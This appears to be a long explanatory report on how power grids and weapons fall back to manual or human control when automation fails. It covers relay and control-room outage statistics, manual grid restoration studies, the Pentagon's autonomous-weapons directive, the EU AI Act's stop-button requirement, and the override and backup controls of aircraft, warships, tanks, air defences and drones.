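Some in the grid industry objected to the bill. In S&C Electric's *Grid Innovation*, a few months before the law passed, Jerry Yakel compared the idea to bringing back horse-drawn carriages because of carbon emissions. S&C makes grid equipment, so it had a commercial interest, but Yakel's objection deserves an answer. Yakel set transmission aside and worried mainly about the bill's reach into local distribution grids. These grids increasingly take power from scattered generators whose output varies, so they need devices that detect faults close to where they happen and software that reroutes power faster than crews could. Replacing installed equipment is also expensive, and Yakel wanted the money spent on more secure digital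 devices.

The objection is right that people are too slow to perform the functions of relays and some other equipment, but analogue equipment doesn't have to be manual. An electromechanical relay contains no software and can still operate in a few hundredths of a second. It is less precise and less convenient than a digital relay, because its moving parts drift, it keeps no detailed record of a fault, and an engineer has to visit the substation to change its settings. The need for a visit is also a serious obstacle to an attacker who wants to change those settings remotely.

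It also matters whether the older technology replaces the digital system or serves as a backup. King's statement was confusing on this point because he spoke of replacing automated systems with "low-tech redundancies", but a redundancy is normally an addition. If the digital system keeps running in normal times, control of the grid slows only when that system fails, and by then the alternative may be no control at all. Chris Cummiskey, a former Homeland Security official, made a similar argument when the bill was in committee. He favored using older technology to restore power and then returning to the digital system. The objection about cost is harder to answer, because an unused backup still needs maintenance and people who remember how to operate it.

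The pilot's main public results were documents. A Department of Energy task force produced a classification of weaknesses in industrial control systems and a reference design for grid OT. In 2022 the department published the national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering" that the law had called for. Engineers using this approach look for the worst thing a hacked computer could do and try to make it physically impossible, for instance with a mechanical limit on a turbine's speed. The "retro" idea remains one option for designers, but it never became a requirement, and no inspector checks whether a utility has considered it.

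### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The most detailed public rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that suits every weapon. In practice, the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and who decides.

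The wording on ending an attack is more specific, but it applies primarily to the weapon itself. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A missile that automatically ends its attack when it leaves its permitted area could meet this requirement even if nobody can recall it.

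The directive also requires that the controls show clearly which actions the person performs and which the system performs, and that they provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". AI in weapons must also follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. No clause requires a mechanical control or a path independent of the weapon's software, and none is a direct counterpart to the nuclear regulator's question about common-mode failure.

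The directive divides weapons by what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided that crews use them in a way that makes other targets unlikely to be in view.
- An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further help once someone has activated it.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

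Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons with having a human on the loop. The Pentagon's directive doesn't ban weapons with neither arrangement, and War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon.

The U.S. Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires an extra review for most of them. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

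Some weapons don't need this approval. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment such as incoming missiles. This is understandable, since their crews may have only seconds to act. The directive also specifies that reducing failures does not mean refusing to fire. But the exemption means that some of the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to intervene don't go through the most senior review, although they must still meet the ordinary requirements for testing and training.

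All the reviewers work inside the Pentagon, and outsiders learn very little about their decisions. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still sharing little information.

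On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It isn't clear from the public record whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the department's directives website still has the January 2023 text.

According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its unpublished targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true because the official was describing current practice.

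Congress may turn part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A later administration would find the requirement harder to drop, but its wording would be no more exact. Bill text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would commit the department to two aims that are in tension, maximising its use of autonomy and AI and keeping human oversight "continuous and rigorous". Congress had not settled the final act by October, when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the Senate's plans.

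A supplier can try to set limits by contract instead. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful, and the dispute went to court.

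### Nuclear use and the UN talks

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

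The first of these promises covers "informing" a decision as well as making it, while the Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision itself. The difference matters because a person can make the final decision and still depend on a warning system that has misread a flock of birds. Neither promise creates an inspection system, and a foreign government would have trouble checking compliance because it would need access to highly secret software. Congress's defence act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. These commitments protect human judgment on paper, but they don't specify a switch or a procedure.

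No treaty deals specifically with autonomy in other weapons. Countries have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement that restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. An expert group took over the talks in 2017. In 2019 the member countries endorsed non-binding principles under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

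The group later received a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its working text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This adds "control" to the American wording, but "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate". The draft relied mainly on each country to review its own weapons and train its own forces.

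Procedure has been as much of an obstacle as wording. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three. But the Assembly can't impose a treaty on countries that don't want one, and those are likely to include some with advanced weapons.

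### AI in the control chain

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical systems such as the power grid. The principles say a person should stay responsible for safety decisions, and they warn against giving such decisions to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They also say an operator should be able to bypass or replace a failed AI component without stopping the whole process. The guidance warns that staff who let AI run a process may forget how to run it themselves. It recommends procedures and fail-safe designs, but following it is voluntary.

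Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which will be binding, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.

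Article 14's stop-button requirement is closer to a required override than anything in the American weapons directive, but the button can be an icon on a screen. If the AI was preventing an overload on a grid, stopping it safely also requires something else to take over at once, and Article 14 doesn't require a mechanical substitute. The company that uses the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

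The EU postponed the obligations for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure can generally assess their own compliance before selling a system, though national authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines. The act excludes AI used solely for military purposes, so its stop-button requirement will not apply to weapons. It also does not cover traditional protective relays, which use no AI.

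## Surveys of power grids: how much is automated and what remains manual

A utility can comply with every rule on backup control rooms and still depend heavily on equipment that acts without human approval. One measure of this dependence is how often the equipment acts. According to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025), protection systems on North America's high-voltage grid operated 19,370 times in 2024, or about 53 times a day. The operators on duty learned about these operations afterwards.

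NERC also recorded 1,085 misoperations that year, in which a relay acted when it shouldn't have, acted too slowly or failed to act. That is 5.6% of the number of operations, down from 6.4% in 2020. NERC attributes 43% of the misoperations to human performance, and the largest share of those to incorrect settings. People choose these settings in advance, sometimes years before a fault exposes a mistake.

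### How far the automation reaches

Galloway's *Written Testimony* (2018) to a US Senate committee described digital relays as prevalent but gave no figure. Galloway headed the North American Transmission Forum, a voluntary association of grid owners and operators formed after the 2003 blackout. He said relay technicians now had to be able to set both digital relays and the older electromechanical ones. A percentage would have limited value, because it would count an old relay on a minor line the same as a digital one on a main link between regions.

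The evidence that substations are normally unstaffed is indirect but fairly persuasive. The eight utilities that FERC studied said their substations generally have heating and cooling, and often a cot or two, but not enough food, water or toilet facilities for people to stay for long.

Generation is easier to count, and in Texas it is moving quickly to equipment that only software can run. Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in the region, puts renewables at 37% of the region's electrical energy in its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, up from 18% in 2017. During one hour on 2 March 2025, the renewable share reached 75.6%. Later that month, the energy stored in spinning machines fell to its lowest level of the year, 118.3 gigawatt-seconds. That is about a quarter above the critical level of 94 in the Texas grid operator's earlier studies, and Texas RE considers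 the margin adequate.

The newest monthly figures, for May 2026, are higher still. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, recorded peaks of 34,498 MW from solar, 29,011 MW from wind and 10,211 MW from batteries. Demand peaked at 77,822 MW that month. The three supply peaks can't be added together, because solar and wind output rarely peak at the same time and batteries tend to discharge when solar output is low. Based on signed connection agreements, ERCOT expected in December 2025 that Texas would have almost 65,000 MW of large-scale solar capacity and more than 37,400 MW of storage within two years.

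The rest of the continent is moving in the same direction. American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's assessment of 2025, reports that solar, wind and batteries are growing rapidly, with batteries growing about as fast as solar. Many of these plants also share suppliers. *Securing the Modern Grid* (Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Chinese manufacturers produce 70 to 90% of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. This concentration makes common-mode failure more of a worry, because a flaw in one popular model could appear at hundreds of sites on the same day.

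Smart meters extend remote control to individual homes. Many have a switch that lets the utility disconnect a customer without sending anyone, but some lack one, so the number of smart meters overstates how many homes a utility can cut off remotely. If a fault or an intruder opened a million of these switches and the utility could not close them remotely, workers would have to visit each home. At 20 homes a day each, 1,000 workers would need 50 days to restore power.

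Utilities are also moving software to the cloud, meaning another company's computers, which they reach over a network. Texas RE describes the expansion as rapid and attributes it to better visibility, analysis of large amounts of data and faster recovery. Culler and colleagues mention Cirrus, an Idaho National Laboratory tool that helps utilities make the move securely. Neither source distinguishes software that studies the grid from software that switches equipment. The distinction matters because a utility that loses cloud-based control may have to send out crews, while losing a cloud-based forecast is a brief inconvenience.

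Artificial intelligence tools in control rooms can also either advise an operator, for instance by flagging a transformer that is likely to fail, or act, for instance by opening a breaker. Culler and colleagues list "AI-powered analytics systems" among the technologies that American state and federal programmes support, which suggests tools that advise. Anderson and colleagues found in 2024 that American operators still carried out most control actions themselves. Texas RE (2026) classes AI as a moderate risk to the grid, without distinguishing between the two uses. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that AI in control rooms mostly advises, and that the automation that acts is older and follows fixed rules, like relays and automatic generation control. Even a tool that only advises can in effect control the grid if the operator has two minutes to decide and no other way to check the advice.

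### How often control rooms lose their software

Control rooms lose parts of their energy management systems (EMS) fairly often. NERC recorded 42 such events in 2024, up from 33 the year before. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor their part of the grid or to control it. No customer lost power as a result, and no generator or transmission line went out of service.

The outages lasted 77 minutes on average between 2020 and 2024, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time. For an average control room, that is about 42 minutes of outage a year, or one outage of average length about every two years.

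The record also seems to have improved. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* refers to 521 events between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 93 a year. For 2020 to 2024, NERC counts 231 events lasting more than 30 minutes, or about 46 a year. But the two counts may use different thresholds. Utilities also report these events voluntarily, so true availability would be lower if any went unreported.

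Software faults cause the most outages, followed by communication and maintenance problems. Outside telecommunications companies contributed to only 13 of the 231 outages. In several of the 2024 events, operators were working at a different site from the control software, and they lost both monitoring and control when the link between the sites failed. One cause of these failures was an expired software licence for the encrypted connection. Another organisation replaced a broken satellite clock, configured the time signal incorrectly and lost its view of the whole system.

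Texas control rooms lost SCADA or EMS five times in 2025, for an average of about 79 minutes, according to Texas RE. Even when the system is working, about 4% of its measurements are missing. Software called a state estimator fills the gaps by calculating which voltages and power flows best fit the available readings. Operators working from paper maps would also have missing measurements, but no software to estimate them. At ERCOT, the state estimator found a solution more than 99.98% of the time.

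These outages do little harm because relays continue to clear faults and power plants continue to respond to changes in frequency. According to an overview of backup arrangements attached to Galloway's testimony, regional coordinators watch the same lines as the utilities beneath them, so they can usually see what the affected control room can't. The backup control room is typically less than an hour away, and each site commonly has two of every major computer component. Few utilities have a third control room.

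A 77-minute outage on a healthy grid will usually end before field crews could reach many substations. The statistics are therefore good evidence of how often the electronics fail, but almost no evidence of how well people would replace them for days or during a blackout. Two investigations published in 2017 examined those cases.

### Restarting a dead grid by voice

One was FERC's study of restoration without SCADA or the EMS. The investigators read the eight volunteers' restoration plans, backup procedures and drill results, visited each volunteer, and discussed several kinds of failure. The mildest was the loss of a few remote terminal units, and a more difficult one was a restoration that started so late that the batteries powering many of the units had run flat. The published findings do not name the participants.

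All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans by hand, but more slowly. Some had planned specifically for a restart without SCADA, while others relied on their general emergency preparations.

The first steps would be much the same as in any blackout. The control room agrees on a strategy with its regional coordinator and calls the black-start power stations. If that call were delayed, station staff at one utility would start the generators anyway, but would wait for an instruction before connecting them to the grid. Field crews drive to the substations along the cranking paths and wait for switching orders by phone or radio. Power-station staff read the frequency, the most urgent measurement, from their own instruments, without needing SCADA. Specially trained workers then join the separate live sections of the grid, known as islands, at substations chosen in advance.

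Reconnecting customers takes more coordination. Each block of demand lowers the frequency slightly, and the generators need enough spare capacity to bring it back up. An operator with SCADA can watch the voltages change on a screen, but without it, someone in each substation has to read a meter and report the number to the control room, where someone else writes it down. Many utilities would use a spreadsheet to track the spare capacity on each island, and FERC suggests a laminated paper copy in case the computers are unavailable too.

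Control-room staff would mark up printed diagrams to follow the state of the grid. Some utilities assign this job to "pinners", who use coloured pins or markers to show which breakers are closed and which lines are live. One utility has a paper map of its entire transmission system with coloured magnets. Substation meters generally show current in amperes while control rooms work in megawatts, so operators also use printed tables to convert between them.

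The paper methods work less well as the grid grows. Once several islands have joined, operators need to know whether the grid could survive another failure, but they no longer have the EMS to check this regularly. One utility planned to use a separate computer model instead, updated with field readings every several hours rather than every few minutes. Some utilities would keep the islands separate for longer, so that a second failure would black out a smaller area. They considered this especially sensible after a cyberattack if it was unclear whether the attacker had gone.

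Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, and crews can extend that by turning off equipment they don't need. But all eight participants estimated that a full restoration could take more than a day even with SCADA, so a substation restored late could lose the direct current that operates its relays and trip coils before power reaches it. Some utilities have permanent generators at the substations on their restoration paths, and several have portable ones. These generators need fuel, and one participant pointed out that a priority delivery contract is little help if the supplier's pumps have no electricity or the truck is behind an electric garage door.

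Voice communication is the other weak point, since every instruction and meter reading depends on it. All the utilities that used SCADA had backup wireless systems, and they owned the ones they would use to reach field crews. They expected public mobile networks to be overloaded. They also had doubts about satellite phones, because many organisations would be competing for limited capacity and the delay makes conversation harder. Most expected traffic to make it hard for crews to reach the substations, and one had arranged for helicopters.

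FERC's evidence is better than a questionnaire would have been, because the investigators saw documents and visited the sites, and the utilities admitted problems, which the promise of anonymity gave them a reason to do. But the evidence is still a collection of statements by eight willing participants. Most of them had never practised restoring power without SCADA, though all had trained operators to cope without it in normal operation. The few that had included its loss in their restoration drills found needs that are hard to foresee at a desk, such as security escorts and better forms for recording meter readings.

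FERC made a reasonable case that restoration by hand is feasible, in the nuclear regulator's terms, at these eight organisations, but not that it is reliable, because no crew energised a line for the study. The result is not a safe guide to a small utility with fewer workers and no backup radio network, or to any utility in 2026 whose experienced switching staff have retired since the visits.

### How many people it takes

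The participants told FERC that they had enough staff. A rough calculation shows how much their staffing needs depend on the number of substations they try to cover.

Suppose that a utility has 300 substations and wants two people at each one around the clock. Most of FERC's participants would use 12-hour shifts, which means two shifts a day:

300 × 2 × 2 = 1,200 person-shifts a day

If each person works five days in seven, the utility needs 1,200 × 7/5 = 1,680 people. Even this is optimistic, because five 12-hour shifts make a 60-hour week and the calculation leaves out illness, travel and workers looking after their own families in the blackout. At four shifts a week, the number rises to 2,100.

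No participant planned to staff every substation. One had divided its substations into three groups. Skilled crews would stay at the base substations day and night and inspect a second group along fixed routes. They would visit the rest only for a reason such as storm damage. Suppose the utility in the example uses 40 substations as bases, patrols another 100 and visits the remaining 160 only when needed. With two people at each base on each of two shifts, the bases need 40 × 2 × 2 = 160 person-shifts a day. If a separate two-person patrol can visit 10 substations in a shift, 10 patrols on each of the two shifts add 40 person-shifts.

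| Plan | Person-shifts a day | Staff at five days in seven |
|---|---|---|
| Two people at all 300 substations | 1,200 | 1,680 |
| Two people at 40 bases, patrols to 100 more | 200 | 280 |
| Two people at 40 bases only | 160 | 224 |

The middle plan needs a sixth of the staff, but readings from a patrolled substation can be 12 hours old, whereas SCADA updates readings every few seconds. Under this plan, the utility would have to accept not knowing the current state of much of its grid for much of the day.

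Fewer sites also mean fewer phone calls. If each staffed substation reports every 15 minutes and a call takes one minute, 300 substations make 1,200 calls an hour, enough to keep 20 people in the control room constantly on the phone, while 40 substations need only about three people. Switching orders require additional calls, which take longer because the worker normally repeats each order back before carrying it out.

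To cover more substations with their skilled staff, some of FERC's participants would send a qualified crew to do the switching at one substation, leave other workers there just to read the meters, and move the crew to the next. These workers might normally maintain power lines or work on construction projects. One utility had concluded from a recent exercise that they need regular refresher training, and another had made videos of particular substations for workers who had never been inside them.

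A large utility could probably manage a few days of this. It would be harder to sustain for the three months of isolation that the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to plan for. If SCADA were also down for that whole period, the same 280 people would have to work 60-hour weeks while others did their usual jobs. NERC also warns that the industry will struggle to keep enough skilled workers as experienced people leave.

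### The "spare tire" assessment

The other investigation began when an industry council that works with the US government asked how utilities would keep the grid running if both the main and backup control systems failed. In the North American Transmission Forum's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), industry specialists assumed that several regions had lost all SCADA and EMS functions for several days. They called their answer a "spare tire", something that gets a driver home at reduced speed.

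The assessment covers operation as well as restoration, so unlike FERC's, it includes the case where control rooms lose monitoring data while the grid is still live. Operators then have to prevent a blackout as demand rises and falls through the day.

The team identified 11 capabilities that operators would need and asked members of the industry to rank them:

1. Voice communication with other organisations
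2. Voice communication within the utility
3. Calculation of the area control error, which shows whether a region is generating too much or too little power, given its agreed exchanges with its neighbours and the frequency of the grid
4. Measurement of frequency
5. Monitoring and control of the transmission system
6. Instructions to power stations, including automatic generation control
7. Sending people to substations to do the job of a remote terminal unit
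8. Estimating the state of the grid and checking whether it could survive another failure
9. Scheduling exchanges of power with neighbouring regions
10. Studying power flows with a separate computer model
11. Forecasting demand and wind

The ranking makes sense for a grid that is still running. If operators can talk to power stations and know the frequency and the area control error, they can keep supply and demand roughly in balance by phone. They can manage without a forecast for a while, or use yesterday's demand instead.

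At least half of the utilities that replied had more than one backup for each of the top four. Monitoring and control of transmission came fifth, outside this group. An operator might have several ways to ask whether a breaker is open but only two ways to see it on a screen. The forum describes the survey as limited and does not say how many utilities replied. The survey also covered only what utilities had installed and what they thought important, so it does not show that they could run a region by phone for three days.

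The forum's conclusions about manual operation are more cautious than the answers FERC received. It identified four limits:

- People with trucks and telephones can't run the grid as efficiently or reliably as SCADA and the EMS do.
- They can't keep it up indefinitely.
- The work would take the same people whom the utility needs for repairs.
- Existing procedures may not explain in enough detail what to do in an emergency that lasts this long.

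The third limit, which is easy to overlook in a staffing plan, is that the line workers assigned to read meters will be repairing power lines, because a storm that destroys communication links also brings those lines down. The calculation for 280 staff holds only if they have no other urgent work.

### Keeping the hand switches

The spare-tire work continued as Supplemental Operating Strategies, and by 2018 the forum planned to consider damage to important substations together with the loss of SCADA. Galloway told the Senate that several members had begun to assume a loss of SCADA in their drills, so the training gap that FERC found had started to close, at least among the forum's more active members. The forum's 89 members served more than 80% of peak demand in the United States and Canada.

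The programme is also nicknamed after MacGyver, a television hero who improvises his way out of danger. Kauffman, in *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, reports a 2026 interview with Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents American investor-owned utilities. Aaronson wants utilities to keep the "pistol grip" handles that workers use to open and close circuits in substations, and sees a risk that the country will lose them. He is also concerned that an attacker might falsify data so that operators no longer know which instruments to believe, though a worker in the substation can still look at the breaker itself.

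Kauffman calls these handles mechanical switches. The part the worker holds is mechanical, but a pistol-grip handle on a control panel usually works through the electrical control circuit, as does the switch on a breaker's cabinet door. The handle bypasses the network and the SCADA software, which helps during a cyberattack. It still needs a charged station battery, so it may not work if the utility has let its batteries age.

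Some of FERC's participants would send technicians to modern substations to read voltages from the digital relays. The relays are good instruments, but using them makes the manual fallback rely on some of the electronics it is supposed to replace. False readings in the relays would go straight onto the paper map.

Security measures can also lock out engineers who need access. *Electric Power Utilities' Cybersecurity for Contingency operations*, a study by Holstein, Cease and colleagues for the international engineering association CIGRE, considers crews from several utilities helping one another after a widespread disaster. A visiting engineer may have no valid password or digital certificate for the devices in another utility's substation. The study concludes that the owner may have to disable the access controls in the first stage of recovery and restore them before customers get their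 power back. While the controls are off, intruders can also get in more easily, and a visitor's infected laptop could spread malware to the equipment that protects the grid.

In the study's timeline for a disaster that stretches every utility's crews, recovery teams are on site with working communications and backup data after three days. By then, a typical substation battery might have been dead for more than two days. The utility's own crews would start much earlier, but any plan that relies on outside help also needs generators and fuel to keep the substations powered until that help arrives.

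Since 2017, officials have returned to some of these problems through CI Fortify and a review of black-start power stations in the eastern and western grids, which FERC published in November 2025. According to Texas RE's summary of its cold-weather recommendations, the review advises utilities to consider checking before every winter that these stations can still start. The existing standard requires a test only once every three years.

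## Inventories and audits of weapons

Unlike NERC, armed forces don't publish counts of how often their automation acts or fails. The public evidence on weapons comes from manuals, war reporting, and audits of American programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that computers enable nearly every function of a modern weapon, from supplying the pilot's oxygen to intercepting missiles. Without those computers, a tank gunner can still aim and fire by hand, but the crew of a missile launcher can do almost nothing.

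### Combat aircraft

The A-10, an American ground-attack aircraft from the 1970s, is the standard example of mechanical reversion. Hydraulic power normally moves its control surfaces. If both hydraulic systems fail, the pilot flips a switch and controls the plane through cables and rods, with no computer involved. In April 2003, Captain Kim Campbell flew a badly damaged A-10 from Baghdad back to base this way and landed safely. Another pilot died in 1991 attempting the same kind of landing. In the nuclear regulator's terms, landing by mechanical reversion is feasible, but cases like these can't show that it is reliable.

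The F-16 has no mechanical backup for its flight controls. Four parallel channels carry the pilot's commands, and an emergency power unit keeps the controls working if the engine stops. The F/A-18 Hornet kept a mechanical backup to its tail surfaces, but the designers of its successor, the Super Hornet, left it out. In the F-35, electricity also powers the actuators that move the main control surfaces, so a pilot who lost all electrical power would have to eject. GAO points out that an aircraft in flight usually can't shut down and reboot its computers during a cyberattack, as an office can.

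Automatic ground-collision avoidance overrides the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and the F-35 also has it. The computer constantly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If waiting any longer would bring the path too close to the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

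The designers' requirements, in order of priority, were that the system do no harm, not get in the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. It therefore takes over only when a pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would almost certainly have acted already. The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre with a switch on the stick. In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona. A rule that a human must always make the final decision would have been fatal there, because an unconscious pilot can't take over. The system relies on an accurate map and accurate data on the aircraft's position.

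### Warships

On most warships, the helm on the bridge sends an electrical signal to hydraulic machinery that turns the rudder. If the signal fails, sailors in the steering compartment at the stern can steer from there, following orders by phone. Many ships also have a hand pump that can move the rudder without power, though very slowly. The engines usually have local control panels beside them, but modern gas turbines still need electronics to regulate their fuel.

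After a 2017 collision, the US Navy decided to replace the touchscreen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. Sailors find a lever easier to use under stress, but a lever can still send an electronic signal, as the pistol-grip handles in a substation can.

Local control takes people, but according to GAO the US Navy has sought smaller crews for decades, partly on the assumption that machines could do some manual tasks. A ship designed on that assumption may have working hand pumps but too few sailors to operate them while others fight a fire. Pentagon officials also told GAO that weapon programme offices may not know which industrial control systems their weapons contain. If they don't know, they can't plan manual substitutes for these systems, which on a ship can run the engines and fire suppression.

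The combat system has no manual backup comparable to the hand pump. A missile in a vertical launch cell cannot be fired without electrical power and target data. If the ship's computers fail, the crew may still have machine guns and other small weapons, but these are little use against an anti-ship missile.

### Tanks and artillery

Tanks have kept more manual controls than any other major weapon. In an American M1 Abrams, a laser normally measures the range, a computer works out the aim, and a motorised stabiliser holds the gun steady while the tank moves. If the computer or the stabiliser fails, the gunner can use an auxiliary sight, a simple telescope aligned with the gun. If the power fails, the crew can turn the turret and raise the gun with hand cranks. They can fire it with a small hand-operated generator, which produces the electric pulse that sets off the round.

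This works much better at short range. Suppose that a gunner without a laser overestimates the range by 10% and fires a round at 1,600 m/s. Ignoring air resistance, the round passes above the aiming point by

h = g · x · Δx / (2v²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, x the true range, Δx the error and v the speed. At 2 km, h is about 0.8 m, which still hits a tank 2.4 m tall if the gunner aimed at its centre. At 3 km, h is 1.7 m and the round flies over the top. An enemy whose electronics work can therefore stay at a distance where manual gunnery mostly misses. The tank may also be unable to move, because its engine has electronic controls too.

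A towed howitzer such as the M777 has handwheels and optical sights, and its crew can calculate the aim from printed firing tables. This is slower and more prone to error, but still produces useful artillery fire. A rocket launcher such as HIMARS is much harder to operate without electronics, because its guided rockets need target data from a computer before launch. Manual operation is also much harder in designs that move the crew away from the gun. In Russia's T-14 tank, the crew sits in an armoured capsule in the hull and can't reach the gun in the turret to load or crank it.

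### Air and missile defence

While a Patriot crew chooses between semi-automatic and automatic mode, Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers and cruisers, has four settings. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes them in *Army of None* (2018):

- In manual mode, a person directs each engagement.
- In semi-automatic mode, the system does part of the work and a person still decides on the shot.
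- A further mode automates more of the sequence, but a person has to act before anything fires.
- In the mode called Auto-Special, the system fires by itself at any target that matches rules the crew has written and activated beforehand.

An Aegis crew can write different rules for different threats, such as a rule that applies only to fast, low objects from one direction. This gives the crew more influence over an automatic engagement than Hawley found Patriot crews had, but they have to write the rules before they know what the attack will look like. According to Scharre, Aegis also has a key-operated switch that prevents the weapons from firing at the hardware level. This switch is probably the closest equivalent in air defence to opening a relay's control circuit in a substation.

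Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence and fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. Its radar tracks both the incoming missile and the gun's own bullets, and its computer corrects the aim to bring them together. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without human action, though an operator can order it to hold fire. In manual mode it needs the operator's permission to fire. A missile at 300 m/s crosses the last 1.5 km in five seconds, so manual mode makes most sense when friendly aircraft are nearby and an attack is unlikely. In a newer version, the operator can also use a camera to aim at small boats. The magazine holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for roughly 20 seconds of fire, so a crew that is late to stop a mistaken engagement may have little ammunition left for a real attack.

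None of these systems can intercept anything if its electronics fail, so a failed system also can't shoot at the wrong target. People need a different weapon to take over. Ukraine has used mobile teams with machine guns against slow attack drones, with some success. In 2025 Russia increasingly flew its drones too high for the guns to reach, and Ukraine turned to interceptor drones, which also depend on electronics.

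### Guided munitions and drones

Nobody can stop an ordinary artillery shell after it leaves the barrel. Guidance makes a shell more accurate but also makes it vulnerable to jamming. Excalibur, a 155 mm shell, steers by GPS signals, which are so faint when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told a US House subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the rate was 6%, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming.

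A crew needs an average of 1.4 shells per hit at a 70% hit rate and about 17 at 6%, and each shell reportedly costs around $100,000. These rates depend on how observers define a hit, but confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post described that May also put the hit rate below 10%. The gunners could go back to unguided shells, losing precision but keeping their artillery in use. That makes this one of the better manual fallbacks in any current weapon.

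For a remotely piloted drone, the radio link is the override. The operator sees through the drone's camera and can turn it away at any moment while the link works. Jamming tends to break the link near the target, just when the operator can finally see what is there. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance, so the ratio of jamming to command signal at the drone is roughly

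J / S = (Pⱼ / Pₛ) · (dₛ / dⱼ)²

Pⱼ and Pₛ are the power of the jammer and of the operator's transmitter, and dⱼ and dₛ are their distances from the drone. If the operator transmits 1 W from 10 km away, the target carries a 10 W jammer, and the drone's receiver can pick out commands through jamming 1,000 times stronger, the link fails 1 km from the target. In practice it often fails earlier, because hills and buildings block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

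Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small first-person-view attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of several causes. Developers responded with onboard software that locks on to a target the operator has picked and steers the drone over the last stretch without the operator's help. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. These estimates are rough, but even half that gain would explain why both sides want the software.

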